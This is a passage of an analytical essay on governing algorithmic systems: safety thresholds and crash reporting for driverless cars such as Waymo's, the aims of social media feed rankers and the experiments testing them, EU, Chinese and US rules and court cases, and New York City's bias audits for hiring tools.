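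A regulator that insisted on statistical proof about deaths would in effect have banned the technology, because only a large fleet in ordinary use could produce that proof. The alternative was to let companies start small and expand while their results were monitored. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and added San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. Gradual expansion resembles Collingridge's advice to keep decisions reversible if the regulator can see the results and is willing to stop a bad service.

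### Rival thresholds

Watching the results still requires some idea of what is safe enough. The lowest common threshold is the safety of the average human driver. If every car in the United States had 10% fewer fatal crashes, nearly 4,000 fewer people would die each year, and anyone who demands a higher standard has to justify the deaths that occur while developers work towards it. The GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, a statement from the association of state highway safety offices, criticizes people for expecting automated cars to be flawless while accepting human drivers' safety record.

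However, the average includes drunk, exhausted and reckless drivers. Suppose careful drivers crash half as often as average ones, and an automated car crashes 20% less often than average. Replacing drivers at random with the automated car would save lives, but a careful driver who switched to it would crash 60% more often. This is a good argument for using a careful driver as the threshold. Others want the cars to be far safer than either kind of driver, and their proposals range from half the human crash rate to a hundredth of it. They often argue that a company should meet a stricter standard than an individual because one faulty update can affect a whole fleet. They also argue that pedestrians never agreed to take part.

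In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles intended to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and that roads become safer overall. The phrase is close to existing traffic law, under which a person drives carelessly if they fall below what people would expect of a competent and careful driver. Members of Parliament could therefore agree on it without agreeing on an acceptable number of deaths. This is another example of what Sunstein called an incompletely theorized agreement, and it leaves the difficult task of deciding what level of safety the phrase requires to whoever has to test a car against it.

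In 2020, the United Nations forum that writes vehicle rules adopted Regulation 157, which shows how a safety test could work for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. When another car cuts in, the system must avoid any collision that a competent and careful driver would avoid. The regulation assumes that this driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and can brake at 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. Engineers can run such a test before deployment, but it covers only situations that someone has modelled, and nobody had modelled a pedestrian under a car. A broader UN regulation, which negotiators planned to adopt in June 2026, relies more on audits of the developer's safety management and on the developer's written case that the system is safe.

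Much of the public debate in these years was instead about whom a car should kill if it could not avoid killing someone. The Moral Machine, an online survey published in 2018, collected about 40 million answers to this question from people in 233 countries and territories. People tended to spare the larger group and the young, although the preference for the young was weaker in several East Asian countries. A German ethics commission had already said in 2017 that software must not distinguish between potential victims by age, sex or physical or mental condition, and that no one could standardise the answers to true dilemmas in advance. It also said that automated cars should be licensed only if they did less harm than human drivers.

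The survey showed that people's intuitions differ, and the commission showed that a majority preference does not settle what the law should permit. Regulators issued permits before the question was resolved, and they were probably right to do so. Dilemmas about whom to spare are rare, and a car can avoid most of them by detecting hazards early and braking. Uber's software could not tell whether Herzberg was a vehicle or a bicycle, so a rule based on age would not have helped.

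### Crash reports without mileage

In 2021 NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* required companies to report crashes involving two kinds of automated driving technology. An automated driving system is meant to do all the driving under certain conditions, as Waymo's does. A Level 2 driver-assistance system steers and controls speed while a person watches the road, and millions of privately owned cars have one. Companies may have to report a crash if either kind of system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

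NHTSA amended the order in 2021, 2023 and 2025. Under the current version, a company has five days to report a crash if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or the vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the five-day rule also applies if a vehicle needed towing. Less serious crashes of automated systems go into a monthly report if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, if the automated car hit something, or if no other vehicle was involved. NHTSA publishes the reports with some details removed. Because the order does not require anyone to define acceptable safety, NHTSA could introduce it while people still disagreed about thresholds.

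The main omission is mileage. Companies do not have to report how many cars they run or how far the cars travel, so nobody can calculate crash rates from the reports. Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily, but other companies do not. In a May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA refused requests to add mileage. It said the order was meant to give early warning of defects, not to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and that more data would mean more work for companies.

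That reason is weak, because most companies that report automated driving crashes must already know how far their cars drive. NHTSA estimates that complying with the whole order takes companies 19,208 hours a year. If each of the 67 companies that report these crashes spent an hour a month reporting mileage, the total would rise by about 4%.

The order has other gaps. A carmaker may never learn that one of its Level 2 cars has crashed, while a rival whose cars transmit detailed data reports every case and looks worse. The Level 2 figures are therefore of little use for judging which system is safer. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* welcomed the decision in 2025 to keep the order but criticised NHTSA for doing little about underreporting. Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep their description of a crash confidential, and they do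 not have to report near misses.

Researchers can partly work around the missing mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types in driverless and human-driven cars. This comparison requires no mileage data and can include every company. It can show, for example, that a smaller share of driverless crashes happen at intersections, but not whether a company's cars crash too often.

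### Waymo's record

Waymo is the only robotaxi company that has driven enough miles for outsiders to check its safety reasonably well. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five urban areas by the end of June 2026. It compares these cars with all human drivers of passenger vehicles in the same areas and on the same types of road, excluding freeways. It adjusts the human crash rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

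| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The crash counts are calculated from Waymo's published reductions. The intervals assume that crashes occur at random at a constant rate and that the human rate is known exactly, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger. Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries, and its mileage is still too small to support firm conclusions about deaths alone. At the death rate Kalra and Paddock used, only about three people would have died if human drivers had covered the same distance.

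The human figures need several corrections, each open to argument. Police never hear about many of human drivers' crashes, so Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported and raises the human rate to match. If police did hear about every human injury crash, the reduction would fall from 82% to about 74%, which is still large. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, so it probably understates its advantage there.

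The comparison with average drivers is a harder problem, because they include drunk people and people in old cars without modern safety equipment, while Waymo's cars are new. Waymo's engineers also compare the software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. To match Waymo's figure, a careful driver would need to have fewer than a fifth as many injury crashes as the average driver. That seems unlikely, but crash statistics alone cannot rule it out.

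Quartz (2026) notes another criticism, that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads the company has already mapped. The results also come from places with little snow, and they cannot be extended to freeways. The benefit also varies by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but front-to-rear crashes fell by only 48% and made up nearly half of Waymo's total. These figures count every crash regardless of who caused it, including those in which someone else drove into a Waymo car.

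An independent study supports the main result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, examined crashes reported between 2021 and 2024. After removing duplicates and irrelevant incidents, its researchers had 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. They judged that a person would normally have reported only 22% of these to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 and 4.06 per million miles. Chance variation in Waymo's count of 64 crashes would by itself put the reduction between about 60% and 76%.

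The institute found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. Its results for all police-reportable crashes varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Together, the studies are strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than average human drivers where they operate. They provide no such evidence about other companies. Cruise had 50 police-reportable crashes in the same data, but the institute could not tell whether that was high because it did not have Cruise's mileage.

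### Recalls and federal law in 2026

NHTSA can require a recall when a vehicle has a safety defect, even if no standard covers the fault. For an automated car, the recall may be only a software update. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 to change how they behaved after a collision. Waymo recalled about 3,000 in December 2025 because they could drive past stopped school buses, which US drivers must not do while children are getting on or off.

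The school bus recall exposed a gap in crash reporting. The order covers crashes, so it does not require a report when a car illegally passes a bus without hitting anyone. Officials in Austin learned about many of the violations from cameras on the school buses. The district also recorded further violations after Waymo updated its software, so it was useful to have someone other than the developer checking the repair.

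Federal law still sets no minimum for how well an automated car must drive. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against the federal safety standards, most of which concern equipment such as brakes and airbags. NHTSA has proposed three changes to adapt those standards to cars without manual controls. In July 2026 the administration was also working on rules for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). A national strategy released on 3 September promises the first safety standards for the competency of automated vehicles, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*. Fischer (2026) stresses in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* that the strategy is guidance and creates no binding duties.

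NHTSA's notice on crash reporting also says that federal policy aims to replace an "onerous patchwork" of state laws. Companies' complaint about the patchwork is reasonable, since crossing a state border does not make a car more or less safe. But California took Cruise off the road by suspending its state permit. If federal law ended state permits before the competency standards were in force, regulators would have to rely mainly on investigations and recalls, which usually begin after something has gone wrong.

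## Social media ranking and what it should aim at

Social media feeds have no shared aim comparable to that of automated driving, where everyone involved wants the car to arrive without hitting anyone. A platform has far more posts than anyone can read, so it must put some first. People disagree about whether those should be posts that hold attention, posts that users say they value, posts that are accurate or posts that make political opponents hate each other less.

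### How a feed ranker works

A feed ranker is the learning system that puts posts in order. Twitter, now called X, published much of its ranking code in 2023, which makes it a convenient example. When a user opened the app, the software went through four steps:

1. It gathered about 1,500 candidate posts, roughly half of them from accounts the user followed.
2. For each post, a model predicted the probability that this user would take various actions, such as liking it, replying to it or reporting it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, count ten such predictions, including one for lingering on a post for at least two minutes.
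3. It multiplied each probability by a weight for that action and added up the results.
4. It sorted the posts by score and applied some filters, for instance to avoid a long run of posts by one author.

With p for each probability and w for each weight, the third step is

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₀p₁₀

Twitter's published weights included 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 13.5 for a reply and −369 for a report. Suppose that the posts Twitter could show a user include a cousin's holiday photo and a post insulting a politician, and that only likes and replies count.

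| | Holiday photo | Insult |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a like | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Probability of a reply | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Score if a reply weighs 13.5 | 0.285 | 0.565 |
| Score if a reply weighs 1 | 0.160 | 0.065 |

The insult ranks above the photo at Twitter's published weight for replies, but below it at a weight of 1. The order flips at a weight of about 4.2. A better model would estimate the four probabilities more accurately, but it could not show whether the weight should be above or below 4.2, because that depends on what the feed is for.

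Twitter explained that it had first set the weights so that each action contributed about equally to the average score. Replies are much rarer than likes, so a high weight on them does not prove that Twitter wanted arguments. Twitter then adjusted the weights to improve its own measures of how the platform was doing, so the final values reflected the company's interests.

From 2017, Facebook counted each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes when ranking posts. Its own researchers found that posts that drew angry reactions were unusually likely to contain misinformation or abuse, and in 2020 Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero.

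### Competing aims

Most platforms aim mainly at engagement, such as clicks, replies and viewing time. They do this because they sell advertising, but engagement also has a principled defence. Economists usually trust what people do (their revealed preferences) over what they say, because survey answers can be careless or self-flattering. On this view, a person who watches forty cooking videos wants cooking videos, and nobody else should overrule them.

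The objection to ranking by clicks is that a click is only a proxy for what someone wants. People slow down to look at a car crash without wanting to see more of them. Many computer scientists would therefore give more weight to stated preferences, which platforms collect through surveys and "show less" buttons. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop at which experts from seven large platforms agreed that using such surveys in ranking can make users more likely to stay. But few people answer surveys, so a model has far less data to learn from than it has with clicks.

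Others want feeds to protect wellbeing, particularly children's. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* (Dittmer, 2026) describes Amnesty International research that found TikTok's main feed can draw children who watch videos about mental health into a run of depressive and suicidal content. A ranker that predicts viewing time cannot detect when someone is watching because they are unwell.

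Some researchers also defend accuracy as an aim for ranking. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, suggest that it might have been useful for Facebook to keep the temporary ranking it used against false claims of voter fraud after the 2020 US election. Researchers who worry more about hostility between parties favour "bridging" feeds, which promote posts that people on both sides would find worthwhile. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, say their goal is to make conflict constructive rather than eliminate it.

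Letting users choose what they see could avoid this dispute only if they can tell what their choices do. *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (2026), a study based on design workshops, found that users often cannot connect their own actions to what the feed shows them, and make up theories instead. A parent who wants fewer videos about dieting may not know whether to scroll past them quickly, press a button or search for something else.

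Any official aim for social media ranking also faces a free-speech objection, because a government that defines what makes a feed good can use that power against its critics' posts. The danger is greatest when the aim is accuracy, since somebody has to decide what is true. The objection has legal force in the United States, where the Supreme Court said in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that a platform engages in protected expression when it selects and arranges posts according to its own content standards. The court left open whether the same is true of a feed that responds only to users' behaviour.

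The objection is a strong reason not to let officials set the ranking weights, but leaving the weights to the owner does not make a feed neutral. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared what X's ranker and a newest-first feed would show the same people in 2023. In the ranked feed, conservative posts were about 20% more common, liberal posts about 3% more common, and posts from news organisations 58% less common. Nobody outside X voted for this mix of posts, although a user who dislikes a platform's politics can leave it more easily than a citizen can leave a country.

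### What Twitter's users said they wanted

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's ranker gave people what they would choose on reflection. They recruited 806 users, whose browsers recorded the first ten tweets Twitter would have shown them, and also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. The table gives the differences between the two sets in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the answers about the newest tweets varied.

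| | Twitter's ranking compared with newest first |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Hostility between political sides | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

Both sets of tweets reflect whom the user follows, so those choices alone cannot explain the anger. Twitter's experiments had shown that the ranked feed kept people on the site longer. So the ranker seems to have held people's attention, at least on political subjects, with tweets they would rather not have seen.

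The researchers then re-sorted each person's twenty or so tweets by that person's own answers. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. It cut hostility towards the reader's own party and left hostility towards the opposing party about the same. People could disagree about whether this is a success, depending on whether they want feeds to satisfy users or to show them other views. Breaking ties in favour of tweets without such hostility reduced the hostility without showing people more of their own side. But the researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to work with, half of them already picked for engagement. A platform with millions to choose from might find civil posts from opponents that users would welcome.

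### Experiments on political attitudes

The audit measured reactions to single tweets. It is harder to determine whether a feed changes what people think over weeks or months, and the results of four field experiments look inconsistent.

The largest of these experiments took place during the 2020 US election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to give randomly chosen users a newest-first feed for three months (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*). These users spent much less time on the platforms. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that the share of content from untrustworthy sources on Facebook rose by more than two-thirds, and exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half. Yet the newest-first feed had no significant effect on polarization, political knowledge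 or other main attitudes.

X let users choose either kind of feed. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one or the other for about seven weeks and paid them to stay on it. About three-quarters had been using the ranked feed and the rest the other, so the researchers could study the effects of switching ranking on and of switching it off.

Switching on the ranked feed moved people's opinions to the right. Compared with people who stayed on the newest-first feed, those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues such as immigration and crime, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Switching the ranked feed off changed none of these opinions, and neither switch affected feelings towards the two parties.

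The researchers' explanation is that people who see the ranked feed start following accounts it recommends, particularly those of conservative activists, and keep following them afterwards. By the end of the study, the newest-first feeds of people who had switched to the ranked feed would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had not. But people who had chosen a newest-first feed before the study may have reacted differently from other users because of differences the researchers could not measure.

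*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; study published in *Science* in 2025) describes two experiments that changed one type of content in participants' X feeds and left the rest alone. A browser extension sent each post to a large language model, which checked it for eight attitudes, such as hatred of the other party or support for political violence. The software flagged any political post that expressed at least four of them. One experiment moved the flagged posts down the feed, and the other, with different participants, added more of them.

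After a week, people who saw fewer flagged posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than a control group, on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The 2.1-degree difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees, so the study is better evidence that an effect exists than of its size. The 1,256 participants did not significantly change how often they reposted or liked things, and about three-quarters noticed no effect on their experience.

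Stray and colleagues ran a longer test with 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. They compared the platforms' own feeds with five alternatives, three of which came from a competition among researchers. Across all five, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party narrowed by 1.5 degrees. That gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States over four decades, so the change reversed roughly two and a half years of growth.

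The drawbacks varied with the ranker. Adding posts from 95 reputable news sources reduced polarization about as much as any of the alternatives, but people who saw them reported worse experiences on the platforms and did not know more about current events. A ranker that promoted constructive posts and demoted abusive ones reduced polarization by a similar amount without significantly lowering satisfaction. None of the alternatives noticeably affected wellbeing. Across all of them, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook but 0.32 more on X, so a platform's existing ranker may not even be the best one for keeping people there.

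Polarization was one of ten main outcomes in that study, and testing ten outcomes is likely to produce an occasional positive result by chance. However, all five rankers had effects in the same direction, and the effect was close to the one Piccardi and colleagues found. Both experiments worked only in desktop browsers, although most people use social media on their phones.

### Why the results differ

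| | Change to the feed | Length | Feelings towards the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Newest first in place of ranked (Facebook, Instagram) | 3 months | No significant change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking switched on or off (X) | 7 weeks | No significant change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer or more hostile political posts (X) | 1 week | 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 colder towards the other party |
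| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankers (Facebook, X, Reddit) | Up to 6 months | Gap between parties 1.5 degrees narrower |

Much of the disagreement arises because the teams changed different things about the ranking algorithm. A newest-first feed replaces the whole ranking, and on Facebook it brought more untrustworthy content and less abuse, whose effects on polarization could cancel out. Piccardi and colleagues changed only people's exposure to the posts most likely to cause hostility. Their result and the null result on Facebook can therefore both be correct.

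It also matters whether an experiment turns ranking on or off. Guess and colleagues turned it off for people who had used it for years. If Gauthier and colleagues are right that ranking's influence persists in the list of accounts a person follows, an experiment like this would miss most of that influence.

The size of the effect is another part of the explanation. Guess and colleagues had enough participants to detect a change in polarization as small as about 0.03 standard deviations. Stray and colleagues found an average effect of 0.027, which the earlier study could easily have missed. Small effects on individuals also do not rule out a large effect on a country. If a platform changed everyone's feed, politicians and journalists would start adapting what they write to the new ranker, and an experiment on a few thousand scattered users cannot measure that.

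Bagchi and colleagues point out a further problem, which the Facebook study did not report. Meta made 63 emergency changes to its ranking around the election, while the experiment was running. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% in this period. Some of the ranked feed's apparent advantage in accuracy may therefore have come from measures that Meta later withdrew. The study's researchers had registered their plans in advance, but platforms have no duty to register changes to their rankers, and the public still does not know when most of the 63 took effect.

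### Governing feeds without choosing an aim

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, does not say what a feed should maximise. It puts most of its duties on very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU:

- They must explain in their terms the main parameters of their rankers and why those matter. Smaller platforms have this duty too, unless they are very small businesses.
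- They must offer at least one version of each feed that does not rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour.
- At least once a year they must assess the "systemic risks" their services create, including risks to elections, free expression, children and mental health, and take reasonable measures to reduce them.
- They must pay for an independent audit every year.
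- They must give approved researchers access to internal data for studying these risks.

A person who values engagement and a person who values accuracy could both accept most of this list, because publishing the parameters, for example, doesn't decide what they should be. Data access is perhaps the most useful duty, because it could let outsiders discover something like Meta's 63 changes while an experiment is still running. The European Commission has shown some willingness to enforce it. In December 2025, in its first such decision under the Act, it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

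The experiments seem to weaken the case for a feed without profiling. On Facebook, a newest-first feed exposed people to more untrustworthy content. On X, switching ranking off did not undo the changes in opinion that switching it on seems to cause. Letting users opt out of profiling is still valuable in itself, but it is unlikely to reduce polarization much.

The Act comes closest to stating an aim in its duty to reduce risks. The list of risks already expresses values, and someone has to decide when a platform has done enough to reduce them. The Commission mostly decides this for very large platforms, and its recent cases have become quite specific about design.

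### Enforcement in Europe

In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive and broke the Act. Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that the Commission objected to features such as infinite scroll, which keeps supplying new videos and may put people into "autopilot mode". It suggested that TikTok change the app or risk a fine of up to 6% of the worldwide turnover of its parent company, ByteDance. ByteDance reportedly hoped for sales of $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

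On 10 July, the Commission made a similar finding against Facebook and Instagram (Euronews, *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features*, 2026). According to Stanciuc (*EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*, 2026), it told Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll or face a fine of up to $12 billion.

Those two cases concern how an app presents its videos and posts more than how it ranks them. The Commission turned to ranking in November. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* announces a finding about the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's recommender system. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reports that the Commission wants the feed changed. According to Dittmer, the concern is that the feed repeatedly exposes young people and vulnerable adults to content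 that can damage their mental health.

All three findings are preliminary, and the companies can contest them or offer changes before the Commission decides whether to fine them. The evidence may also be disputed. Milli and colleagues note that many people blamed YouTube's recommendations for leading viewers to extremist channels, until later studies found that viewers often arrived through subscriptions and outside links. TikTok's main feed depends less on these, so the comparison is imperfect. The experiments that found no effect on wellbeing studied adults on other platforms, so they do not rule out harm from TikTok either.

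Dittmer welcomes the cases but wants binding design rules for every platform instead of case-by-case investigations. Such rules would be clearer for companies and quicker to enforce. They would also require legislators to decide in advance some questions the Act leaves open, such as whether an adult may choose an endless feed.

### China's recommendation rules

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require companies to uphold "mainstream value orientations" and actively spread "positive energy", a phrase the Communist Party uses for uplifting and loyal content. The free-speech objection applies in full, since officials decide what counts as positive. Services able to shape public opinion must also file details of their algorithms with the authorities.

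The stated aim is still imprecise. Engineers can't calculate positive energy any more than they can calculate fairness, so in practice they have to guess what a regulator will object to. The rules do make it clear that the regulator makes the final decision.

Other parts of the Chinese rules resemble European ones. Companies must tell users that an algorithm is choosing for them and publish its basic principles. They must let users switch recommendations off and delete the personal tags used to target them. They may not design algorithms that addict users. Two governments with opposed ideas about speech have both required disclosure and an off switch, which suggests that people can agree on these measures without agreeing on what a feed is for. However, the same measures can serve very different purposes, since filings may help independent researchers in Europe and censors in China.

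### American courts

The United States has no federal equivalent of either law, so much of the pressure on feed design comes from lawsuits by families, school districts and states. Section 230, part of a 1996 statute, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, and the First Amendment protects a platform's own expression. Plaintiffs therefore base their claims on the product's design rather than on particular posts.

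Judges have disagreed about when Section 230 protects platforms from lawsuits over their feeds. In 2023 the federal judge in charge of many of these cases ruled that it barred product-defect claims about endless feeds and engagement-driven algorithms, but allowed claims about weak parental controls and age checks. In 2024 a federal appeals court considered the case of a ten-year-old girl who died attempting a choking "challenge" that TikTok's feed had shown her. The court held that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own speech, so Section 230 did not protect them. The argument that ranking is expression, which helps platforms against regulators, can therefore hurt them when a family sues.

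Juries began to decide such cases in March 2026. In Los Angeles, a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a suit by a young woman who had used their apps since childhood, and awarded $6 million. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. In New Mexico, a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law. The state had accused Meta of misleading the public about how safe its platforms were for children.

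The New Mexico case was about misleading the public, as was part of California's case against Cruise. A negligence case requires more of jurors, who have to judge whether a reasonable company would have designed the product differently. They do not have to specify the better design, so Meta's engineers cannot learn from the Los Angeles verdict how much weight to give a reply when ranking posts.

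## New York City's bias audits for hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers to publish exact figures on how their hiring software treats different groups of applicants, but sets no minimum for them. The Los Angeles jury, by contrast, did judge Meta and YouTube negligent, but gave their engineers no figure to aim for. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), New York was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

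### Which tools count

The City Council passed the law in late 2021 and left the details to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which also enforces it. The department's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) lists two drafts and two public hearings before the final rule that April.

The law covers "automated employment decision tools", which use machine learning, statistics or similar methods to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. Under the department's reading of that phrase, a tool is covered if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule people or other evidence (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026).

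Coverage can therefore depend on how an employer weights a tool's score. Suppose two firms rent the same CV-scoring tool. One gives the score 40% of the weight in its decisions, the interview 35% and work history 25%, so the law applies. The other gives the interview 34% and the other two 33% each, so it doesn't. The same model scores the second firm's applicants with no audit and no notice. Few employers write their weights down, and outsiders can't check them. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) recounts how industry lobbying helped to shape the definition and to keep age, disability and pregnancy out of the audits.

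An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias by sex and race at least once a year, and must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell candidates that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. DLA Piper says this notice must also tell candidates of a right to opt out. Wright and colleagues read the law more narrowly. On their reading, the employer has to offer another way to apply only if some other law requires it, for instance because of a disability, so most candidates could opt out only by not applying.

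Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law doesn't specify whether a violation is one tool, one job advert or one applicant, so nobody can be sure how large the fines for ignoring it would be.

### Impact ratios and the four-fifths rule

Each audit reports two figures for every group. For a tool that picks people, the selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool advances. The impact ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The auditor calculates these figures for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two, but may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

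US regulators have long judged such ratios by the four-fifths rule, set out in federal guidelines from 1978. Agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The women in the example are exactly at four-fifths. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal workplace civil rights law, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb", partly because it ignores how many people are in each group. Suppose a tool treats everyone alike and advances half of all applicants. In a group of 20, it would by chance advance fewer than eight about 13% of the time, giving a ratio below 0.8.

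Local Law 144 doesn't adopt this rule or any other pass mark. According to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, the city has said in its guidance that employers don't have to act on an audit's results. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3, keep using the tool and still comply with Local Law 144, although it might be breaking discrimination law.

Because the law sets no pass mark, people who disagree about how much inequality is tolerable could all support it. The law is still not neutral about fairness, because an impact ratio compares only the share of each group that a tool selects. A tool can do well on that measure while its errors fall mostly on one group. The same mathematical conflict between measures of fairness was behind the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe.

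Many tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these tools, auditors calculate the share of each group that scores above the sample's median. Employers rarely interview half their applicants, and the cutoff can change the result. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, but the women's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower.

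| | Men | Women | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above the median, as the audit counts it | 540 | 460 | 0.85 |
| Score in the top 5%, whom the employer interviews | 60 | 40 | 0.67 |

The audit would report a ratio well above 0.8, but the ratio for the interview list would be well below it. With this many applicants, even the gap at the median would arise by chance less than once in a thousand audits. Gerchick and colleagues recommend reporting results at every point in the range of scores, so that readers can look up the result at the cutoff an employer uses.

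The ratios also don't measure whether the tool can distinguish good candidates from bad ones. A program that ignored the CVs and gave everybody a random score would get ratios close to 1 in any large sample. Raji and colleagues advise checking first whether a system works, but the law does not require this check.

### Applicants of unknown race or sex

Auditors can only count people whose group they know, and many applicants don't state their race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing answers could change the ratio between two groups' selection rates. Suppose a tool selected 40 of the 100 applicants known to belong to a group, and the comparison group's selection rate is 0.5. The audit reports a ratio of 0.8 (0.4 divided by 0.5), leaving out another 50 applicants whose group is unknown.

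If all 50 belonged to the group and the tool had rejected every one of them, the group's selection rate would be

40 / (100 + 50) = 0.27

and if the tool had selected every one of them, it would be

(40 + 50) / (100 + 50) = 0.60

Dividing both by 0.5 gives an impact ratio between 0.53 and 1.2. At 0.53 the tool is well below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, and at 1.2 it favours the group.

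The researchers say neither extreme is likely. The employer could also easily narrow the range, because it knows which of the 50 people the tool selected, even if it doesn't know which group they belong to. If the tool selected 20 of them, then in the worst case the group includes all 30 rejected applicants and none of the 20 selected, and in the best case the reverse. With the comparison rate still at 0.5, the ratio then lies between 0.62 and 1.0. The law requires employers to publish the number of people left out, but not how many of them the tool selected.

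Race or sex was missing for some applicants in 83% of the published audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, and in several it was missing for far more applicants than it was known for. Where an audit gave the number missing, they recalculated its ratios. Under the extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure dropped to 28%.

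### What employers published

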